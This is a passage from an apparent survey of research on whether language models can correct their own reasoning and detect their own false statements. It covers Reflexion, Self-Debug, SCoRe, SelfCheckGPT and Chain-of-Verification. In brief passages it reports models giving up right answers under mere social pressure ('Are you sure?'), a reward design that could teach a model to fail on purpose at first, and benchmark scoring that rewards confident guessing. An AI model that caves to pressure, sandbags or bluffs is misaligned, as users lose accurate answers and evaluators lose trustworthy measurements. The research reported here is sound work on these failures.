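Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematical solutions. In 33% of them the comments misidentified where the error was, and in 61% they suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good advice incorrectly.

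### Reflexion and Self-Debug: feedback from failed attempts

A crash can reveal a mistake in a program that its author might miss when rereading it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses such failures to guide a model's next attempt. The model attempts a task, an evaluator decides whether it succeeded, and after a failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes up to three of these notes.

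In a text game set in a house, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug and went looking for the lamp, but never switched it on. The model then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. A simple rule triggered these notes when the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Within 12 attempts the system completed 130 of 134 such tasks, 22 percentage points more than the same system without notes.

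For programming, the model wrote up to six tests from the task description, ran its program on them and reflected on any failures. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, and from 7.5% to 15.0% (three problems to six) on 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

The model's own tests caused this. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed them were wrong. On MBPP the figure was 16.3%, so the system often stopped before it had a correct program. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were right, so the feedback often led the model to try to repair a program that already worked. This feedback comes only partly from outside the model. Running a program determines its actual output, but the model decides what the output should be. If the model misreads the task, its tests can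 contain the same mistake as its code.

Shinn and colleagues tested their method with parts removed on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on the first attempt and 68% with both tests and notes. With notes but no tests it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful changes. With tests but no notes it stayed at 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

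In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models explain their code line by line before judging it, as some programmers do with a rubber duck. In one example, the model had to find customers with both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". Its first database query selected orders with either status. While explaining the query, the model identified the mismatch and replaced "or" with "and". The second query returned nothing because no single order can have both statuses. The third looked up each group separately and kept the customers in both.

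The researchers also measured how much depended on running the code. This table gives the best result for each kind of feedback:

| Task and model | First program | Revised without running code | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python, Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| C++ to Python, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.4% | 80.6% |

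Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, could see all ten tests that determined its score in the translation task and keep revising until it passed them. On MBPP it saw only one of the three tests, so its gains there are better evidence that the programs improved in general. Codex still made some gains without running any code, and they were larger than those Self-Refine achieved in mathematics.

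In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found that the gains from having a model repair its own code were often modest and sometimes absent, once they accounted for the extra computation that repair requires. Feedback from a stronger model helped considerably more, and in a small trial GPT-4 did much better with human feedback than with its own.

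### Three charges against the early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined how earlier researchers had measured gains from self-correction. (This Huang is not the one who trained PaLM on its own majority votes.) Two members of the group had also worked on Self-Debug, and they recommended using test results and other outside feedback. Their criticism concerned models correcting their reasoning without such feedback.

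Their main charge was that some experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Reflexion did so on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model never saw the right answer, but a program told it after each attempt whether it had succeeded. RCI, another method from 2023, did the same in mathematics and common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the key, allowing two rounds of revision:

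| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, the score can't fall, because the program never lets the model change a right answer. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. If a model is told that its CommonsenseQA answer is wrong and tries two of the other four options at random, it will find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

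GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonsenseQA without the answer key is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revision prompt pushed the model towards another option, since the wrong ones often look relevant. They therefore tried other wordings with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. When the prompt simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. None of the wordings they tried improved accuracy, though the strongest model's result is closer to no gain than to harm.

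They also objected that comparisons ignored the cost of extra calls to the model. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Earlier researchers had compared three debating copies with a vote among three answers, although the debate generates more answers than that. Huang and colleagues made the numbers equal on GSM8K:

| Answers generated | Debate | Majority voting |
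|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on the 76.7% accuracy of a single answer, but by less than counting votes did, and a second round of debate added nothing. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works as an indirect way of voting.

Huang and colleagues' last criticism was that some first prompts were weaker than the revision prompts. In Self-Refine's task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, while the feedback prompt required it to identify those that were missing. With these prompts, ChatGPT had improved from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

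This affects one of Self-Refine's seven tasks and does not explain the gains in the others. Madaan and colleagues also partly accounted for the extra computation by comparing the refined output with four independent drafts from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. Huang and colleagues accept that revision can improve the style or safety of a model's output, which models judge better than they judge their own reasoning.

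### How a second look lowers the score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then reviews all its answers, corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones and makes 10 of the 70 right ones wrong. It now has 70 + 6 − 10 = 66 right answers, even though it corrected a fifth of its mistakes and kept six out of seven right answers.

In general, let A be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

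A + (1 − A)f − As,

so revision helps only if f/s is greater than A/(1 − A). In the example, f is 20% and s is 14.3%, which gives a ratio of 1.4, but at 70% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 2.3. At 95% it has to exceed 19. The better a model's first answers are, the more discriminating its review must be. GPT-4 started the GSM8K experiment with 191 right answers out of 200, so it had 9 to fix and 191 to spoil.

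A judge can meet this condition without being excellent. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result for models that check their reasoning as they go. Checking improves accuracy if both kinds of checking error stay within certain bounds, and a fairly weak verifier can stay within them.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model's revision may fail because the model did not find its mistake, or because it found the mistake but could not correct it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first faulty step, with almost perfect agreement. For the fifth,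 a program did most of the marking. One solution to a sorting task drops the word "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, but its final answer still lists all four words in the right order.

GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first mistake, or recognising that there was none, but it was right only 52.9% of the time. The problems were simple, and people without special training had easily agreed on them.

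To test correction, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model kept the steps before that point, sampled a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the title somewhat overstates the result. Giving the location also revealed that there was a mistake, which the model would not otherwise have known.

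The net effect depends on the starting accuracy here too. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they measured for tracking objects, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

They also simulated imperfect error finders. In most tasks, gains exceeded losses once the finder was right about 60 to 70% of the time. They then trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on four tasks and tested it on the fifth. In four cases out of five, it found errors better than the prompted large model, but its best score was 38%, still far from accurate enough. Error finding remained difficult after 2023. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution.

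### "Are you sure?"

Users often ask a model to check its answer again. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment, which used ten models, seven sets of multiple-choice questions and five ways of expressing doubt. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

| Model | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
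|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 61.6% | −35.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.9% | −19.7 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8% | −6.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 10.3% | −5.5 |

The models could distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones to some extent. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers but only 10.4% of its right ones. Since 88.4% of its answers were right to begin with, it changed about 35 wrong answers and 92 right ones for every 1,000 questions, so its accuracy would have fallen even if every changed wrong answer had become right.

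How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and adding "I don't think so" in front of it increased the drop to 22.9 points. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong caused a drop of about the same size. The simulated user objected to right and wrong answers alike, so the objections contained no information about the original question, and the models were giving in to social pressure. Fine-tuning one open model on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

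A model that changes its answer under such questioning has therefore not necessarily found a mistake. The experiment also shows that review prompts are hard to write, because any hint of a mistake can itself change the answer.

### When correction works: the 2024 survey

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They argued that a fair experiment must start from the best first answer the model could have given with the same information. By this standard, it is unfair to let a model use a search engine only for corrections, because it could have searched before answering. Letting a model run its program and then repair it is fair, because the program can't be run until the model has written it.

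By this standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone had made self-correction work on general tasks. It did work on unusually suited tasks, such as questions whose answer is a list, because a model can check the items one at a time. Self-correction also worked with dependable outside feedback, and with fine-tuning on large amounts of data. They classified Reflexion's programming experiments as fair and its use of the answer key on HotpotQA as unrealistic.

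The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares three approaches to self-correction (prompting, outside feedback and fine-tuning) on common sense, mathematics and programming. It reports that self-correction can improve accuracy. This is compatible with the survey, which had found that two of the three approaches could work.

### SCoRe: training a model to correct itself

In September 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind) showed that training could make a model better at revising its answers without outside feedback. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of MATH problems right at the first attempt. When asked to correct any errors, it fixed its answers to 4.6% of all problems but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, so its score fell to 41.4%.

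Fine-tuning a model on successful corrections, as STaR does with solutions, did not improve its second attempt. When the training data also included right answers left unchanged, the model mostly learned not to change its answers. After training on pairs of wrong and right solutions, the model scored only 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. One reason is that such data contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on such pairs became better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

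Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty, since the model keeps generating new attempts as it changes, but it has another. A model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating itself, so it has little reason to learn to revise. SCoRe, the new method, therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers while holding the first answers close to the original model's. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one of

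α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, spoiling a right one costs 2, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

Taken literally, this makes a wrong answer followed by a right one more profitable than two right answers (a total of 3 against 2). A model might therefore learn to fail on purpose at first. The results give little sign of this, since first answers improved on MATH and fell by only 1.3 points on HumanEval:

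| | First answer | Fixed | Spoiled | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 64.6% |

The programming results are for Gemini 1.0 Pro. In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 (192) is divided by 7. It first answers 1. It then replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, gets 24 and finds the correct remainder, 3.

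On MATH, the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Its second answers scored 23 points higher than the original model's. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In programming, it corrected nearly twice as many wrong answers as the original model.

SCoRe also holds up when computation is taken into account. Majority voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. The training used an answer key, but the model worked without one afterwards. Kumar and colleagues trained only a single round of revision, so they could not say whether further rounds would help.

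### Reasoning models that backtrack

Kamoi and colleagues named OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, as one of the first products that could correct itself, in talk slides for their survey. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often stop to check a step or try another approach without a separate prompt telling them to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found, in tests on four sets of mathematical problems, that these reflective steps often made up a third or more of what the tested models wrote, and that their frequency did not reliably follow the problem's difficulty.

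Self-corrections are hard to count. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait" and "on second thought", but warns that this does not measure real revisions. The mathematics rubric in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) covers changes of direction and excludes minor arithmetic corrections, so the corrected remainder in SCoRe's example might not count.

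Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoided the problem by tracking whether the answer changed during a chain of thought. A model marked every point where a possible final answer appeared, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. In eight reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

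These figures are better than they look, because a reflection that follows a right answer has nothing to correct, and a small gain is still better than the losses of 2023. The method also does not count corrections made before the first complete answer. If a model notices a mistake halfway through a calculation and fixes it, Kang and colleagues count the result as a successful first try.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text, gives a more favourable picture of backtracking. A model settled on one multiple-choice answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option whose wording most resembled the question. The paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate,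 but the comparison can't establish this because the cases with and without a switch involve different questions, and only 52% of the switches led to the right answer.

Reflections may be more useful for training a model than for correcting its answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, while keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Only 0.3 points of this gain came from later corrections, and the rest came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that a solution with many reflections shows several ways of solving the same problem.

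Stopping a model once it had produced a few plausible answers saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, about as much as the reflections had added.

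## Can a model detect its own false statements without consulting sources?

When a model rereads its own reasoning, it often finds nothing wrong or changes a correct answer. A program can check statements of fact differently, by asking the model the same question several times without showing it the earlier answers, then comparing the results. From 2022 to early 2024, researchers built several detectors that work this way, none of which consulted outside sources. They caught a large share of false statements, but mostly those that the model did not repeat across its answers.

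### Asking for the probability that an answer is true

The simplest method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had models with up to 52 billion weights answer a question, then put the question and answer into a new prompt with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

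Good calibration alone does not make such a number useful for detecting errors. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to distrust. The researchers therefore also used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − c)²,

where p is the reported probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.24. One that reports 90% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one scores 0.01, and lower is better.

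The largest models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. When the 52-billion-parameter model judged its own answers in trivia, arithmetic and programming, the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers in general. It judged short answers better if the prompt also showed five answers it had sampled for the same question.

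The calibration failed in several cases. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell. Without worked examples, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, presumably because a model's wrong answers are the ones it rates as plausible. Models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, raising the odds to the power 1/2.5, largely corrected this on three tests. The adjustment turns a reported 99% into 86%.

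Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. The model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training for this task had not included such articles.

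On new trivia questions, the model gave a higher prediction to a question it could usually answer than to one it could not in 86% of such pairs. This fell to 61% on a story-completion test that it had not trained on, where chance is 50%. The model had partly learned which questions are hard for any model. When two models were trained on different text, each gave only slightly higher predictions to the questions that it alone could answer (46% against 41% for one of them).

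### SelfCheckGPT: comparing a text with further samples

P(True) requires token probabilities, which ChatGPT's users did not have in early 2023. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used only the text of several sampled responses. They reasoned that a model which has often read that Lionel Messi is a footballer will write this in every sample, but will give a John Smith different professions because it has no strong preference among them.

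The program sends the same prompt N more times. For each sentence of the original text and each sample, it asks a model whether the sample supports the sentence, and records x = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else. The sentence's score is the average,

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N,

and a high score suggests a hallucination. Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist named Anna Feld, and the program samples five more:

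| Sentence | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Graz. | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| She studied in Vienna. | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| She won a national prize in 1962. | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the statement about the prize. But if Feld was born in Linz and the model writes Graz every time, the first sentence gets the best possible score even though it is false.

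To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found errors in 73% of them, even though they had picked subjects with long Wikipedia articles. They then drew 20 samples per passage. Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flagged sentences that deserve the flag as the threshold loosens. In this table, the middle column gives the best result from GPT-3's own token probabilities:

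| Task | Random guessing | Token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sentences with any error | 73.0 | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| Finding major errors in passages that are not wholly invented | 29.7 | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| Finding accurate sentences | 27.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging sentences at random already scores 73. The second row is closer to what a user of a better model would face, where most of a text is accurate and a few statements are badly wrong. In that case the method clearly beats guessing but is far from reliable.

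The method also takes a lot of computation. Passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 comparisons. Four samples worked nearly as well, giving a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings of whole passages, compared with 0.78 for 20. Checking the text against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of against samples, raised the correlation to 0.86.

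### Looking for contradictions

When two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, whereas disagreement among samples only suggests an error. Mündler, He and colleagues therefore tried to provoke contradictions by generating one extra sentence at a time (*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, 2023).

In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A small program reduced this to a subject, a relation and an object, and removed the object. Given the preceding text and the gap ("He; was born; _"), ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960. It was then prompted to explain whether the two sentences contradict each other and to conclude with yes or no. When the answer was yes, it rewrote the original sentence without the disputed detail, leaving only that Freeman was born in the United States.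 According to Wikipedia he was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. Both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs.

The gap keeps the second sentence on the same subject but still allows it to contradict the first. Asking the model only for a paraphrase or for the next sentence exposed fewer contradictions.

In descriptions of 30 subjects, the method provoked contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. The researchers could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or other web text, so a detector that relies on documents would probably have missed them. But a contradiction doesn't reveal which sentence is false, so without a source the system can only delete the conflicting detail, not correct it.

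When ChatGPT checked its own descriptions, 84.2% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 83.2% of those that the researchers had identified. Rewriting removed 89.5% of the contradictions. Mündler and colleagues report that the rewritten texts kept all the informative content, but they counted a sentence as informative if it provoked no contradiction, so a false statement that ChatGPT always repeats would also count as informative. Detection took 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, about 4 cents per text at the time.

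### Cross-examining one model with another

A model may give the same false answer whenever it gets the same question, but contradict that answer when asked a related one. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) looks for such contradictions with a method based on courtroom cross-examination. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, can follow up for up to five rounds, and then labels the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner may be the same model with a different prompt.

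In one case, the claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The examiner asked who Augustus was, whether emperors commonly wore beards and who had ruled before him. The examinee replied that beards were not common. In a follow-up, it said that no known records or paintings showed Augustus with a beard, and the examiner rejected the claim.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods on questions from several collections. One asked ChatGPT whether it was sure of its claim, and the other told it in advance to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The results for two of the collections were:

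| Method with ChatGPT | LAMA: false claims caught | LAMA: rejections that were justified | TriviaQA: false claims caught | TriviaQA: rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 25.2% | 82.3% | 17.9% | 79.9% |
| "I don't know" allowed | 52.4% | 49.1% | 66.5% | 48.7% |
| Cross-examination | 70.7% | 85.1% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 75.8% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 84.5% |

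ChatGPT got about 19% of the LAMA questions wrong. Cross-examining each answer once would therefore catch about 135 of the 191 false answers in every 1,000 and wrongly reject about 24 true ones. That makes the method useful, though it took about seven questions per claim.

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked for the number of vertices, it again said eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. Both of the model's statements would be correct for a cube, so they are consistent with each other. The researchers suggest that some errors belong to sets of false but mutually consistent statements, which are hard to expose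 by cross-examination.

### Chain-of-Verification and the case for separate prompts

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) presents a four-step method that uses questions to correct a text as well as to judge it.

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
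2. It reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago.
4. It writes a new answer with these results in view and leaves Clinton out.

The third step can work in several ways. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and their answers in one go, with the draft still in the prompt. In the factored version, each question goes into a prompt of its own, without the draft. A further version adds a step in which the model explicitly compares each answer with the draft. The researchers tested all three on biographies by the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, and used a program with access to documents to estimate the share of correct facts:

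| Method | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version cut the false facts in a biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while the true ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Lists like the one of politicians lost a larger share of their correct names. The most precise version reduced the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a drop of more than a third that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

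The checking questions should be answered in a prompt that doesn't include the draft, because a language model predicts each token from everything in its prompt. If the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, "New York" becomes a more probable answer to the checking question, and the check then repeats the error. A yes-or-no question can have the same effect because it contains the claim itself. On a harder set of lists, open questions in separate prompts gave better results than yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with the claims in yes-or-no questions whether they were true or false.

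A separate checking question can also be easier to answer than the original one. Only about 17% of the names in LLaMA's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. To check a name, the model has to recall that person's birthplace, which biographies usually state outright, rather than recall who was born in a given city. This advantage disappears when the model lacks the fact altogether. For very rare facts, a commercial system that searched the web did better than Chain-of-Verification.

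### Training on the results of consistency checks

All these methods repeat their checks for every new text. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) instead used the checks to choose training data, much as Google's researchers had used majority votes on reasoning problems. A set of statements is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from it.

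In the version without human labels, the model writes a seed statement and other statements that the seed implies or contradicts, then estimates the probability that each is true. If the seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything it contradicts must be false. If the seed is false, the others can be either true or false. A program considers every way of labelling the statements that follows these rules and picks the one with the highest product of probabilities.

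Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to the implied statement that the national parliament meets in Sydney, and 0.7 to the contradictory statement that Canberra is the capital. The best labelling with a true seed scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036, and the best with a false seed scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5. It then fine-tunes the model on the corrected labels.

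The related statements can also support a false seed statement. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the parliament being in Sydney and 0.4 to it being in Canberra, labelling the seed true scores 0.252 and labelling it false scores 0.168, so the model trains on its mistake.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method helps on questions that meet two conditions. The model must answer a related seed question correctly with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct seed answer must raise its accuracy on the new question, on average, by a factor of at least 1/p\*. For example, if p\* is 0.8 and the model starts at 40% accuracy, a correct seed answer must raise that to at least 50%. The proof doesn't establish how often real questions meet these conditions.

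On CREAK, a test of true and false claims about people, places and things, the method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 71.7% to 83.5% without labelled training claims. Without the consistency step, the model reached 77.5%. However, a version trained on seed statements alone reached 80.0%, and results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. The comparison between statements may account for only a small part of the gain.

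### Semantic entropy and the errors that repeat

Samples can differ in wording and still agree, which complicates any count of agreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure that ignores wording. It samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, which it tests by asking whether each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the total probability of group i. To simplify, give ten sampled answers equal weight. If eight name Canberra in various phrasings and two name Sydney, H is 0.50. If the ten are spread evenly over five cities, H is 1.61. If all ten name the same city, H is 0, whether that city is Canberra or Sydney.

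*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objected that semantic entropy lacked a proper theoretical basis and derived it from the established theory for classification. That theory divides uncertainty into the spread of answers under the given model, which semantic entropy estimates, and uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods on several question-answering tests.

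The detectors in this section rely on agreement among samples, which shows what a model tends to say. Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that true statements vary less between samples than false ones. This held well enough for GPT-3's biographies, where invented details differed from sample to sample, but it fails for misconceptions that are common in the training data. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can be consistently wrong, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no external data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

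### Why models guess

If a model's probabilities and samples contain so much information about its errors, why doesn't it say when it is unsure? *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for pre-training and another for what follows.

The first part concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. Any language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that

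error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ.

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday, V/E is only 1/364, since one date is right and the other 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Pre-training keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong half the time, and the model must be almost always wrong.

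How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing, since many facts that appear only once suggest that many others were missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training, even if the text contains no errors.

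Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but tests discourage this. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability p then earns

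p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering. They want this rule in the leading benchmarks, because a model that guesses would still win on those if only special hallucination tests penalised it.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also create an incentive to sound confident, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and reward models learn this preference. Another objection is that no scoring rule can remove hallucinations entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that, if this is correct, developers can only manage and disclose the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database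 of answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. This is compatible with the proof if abstaining counts as a failure to match the truth but not as a falsehood.

Giving a model permission to abstain has had mixed results. In the 2023 tests by Cohen and colleagues, about half of ChatGPT's "I don't know" replies on LAMA and TriviaQA were to questions it otherwise answered correctly. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A detector that compares samples would have caught this error because the three answers disagree.

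## Can a model check its statements against outside sources?

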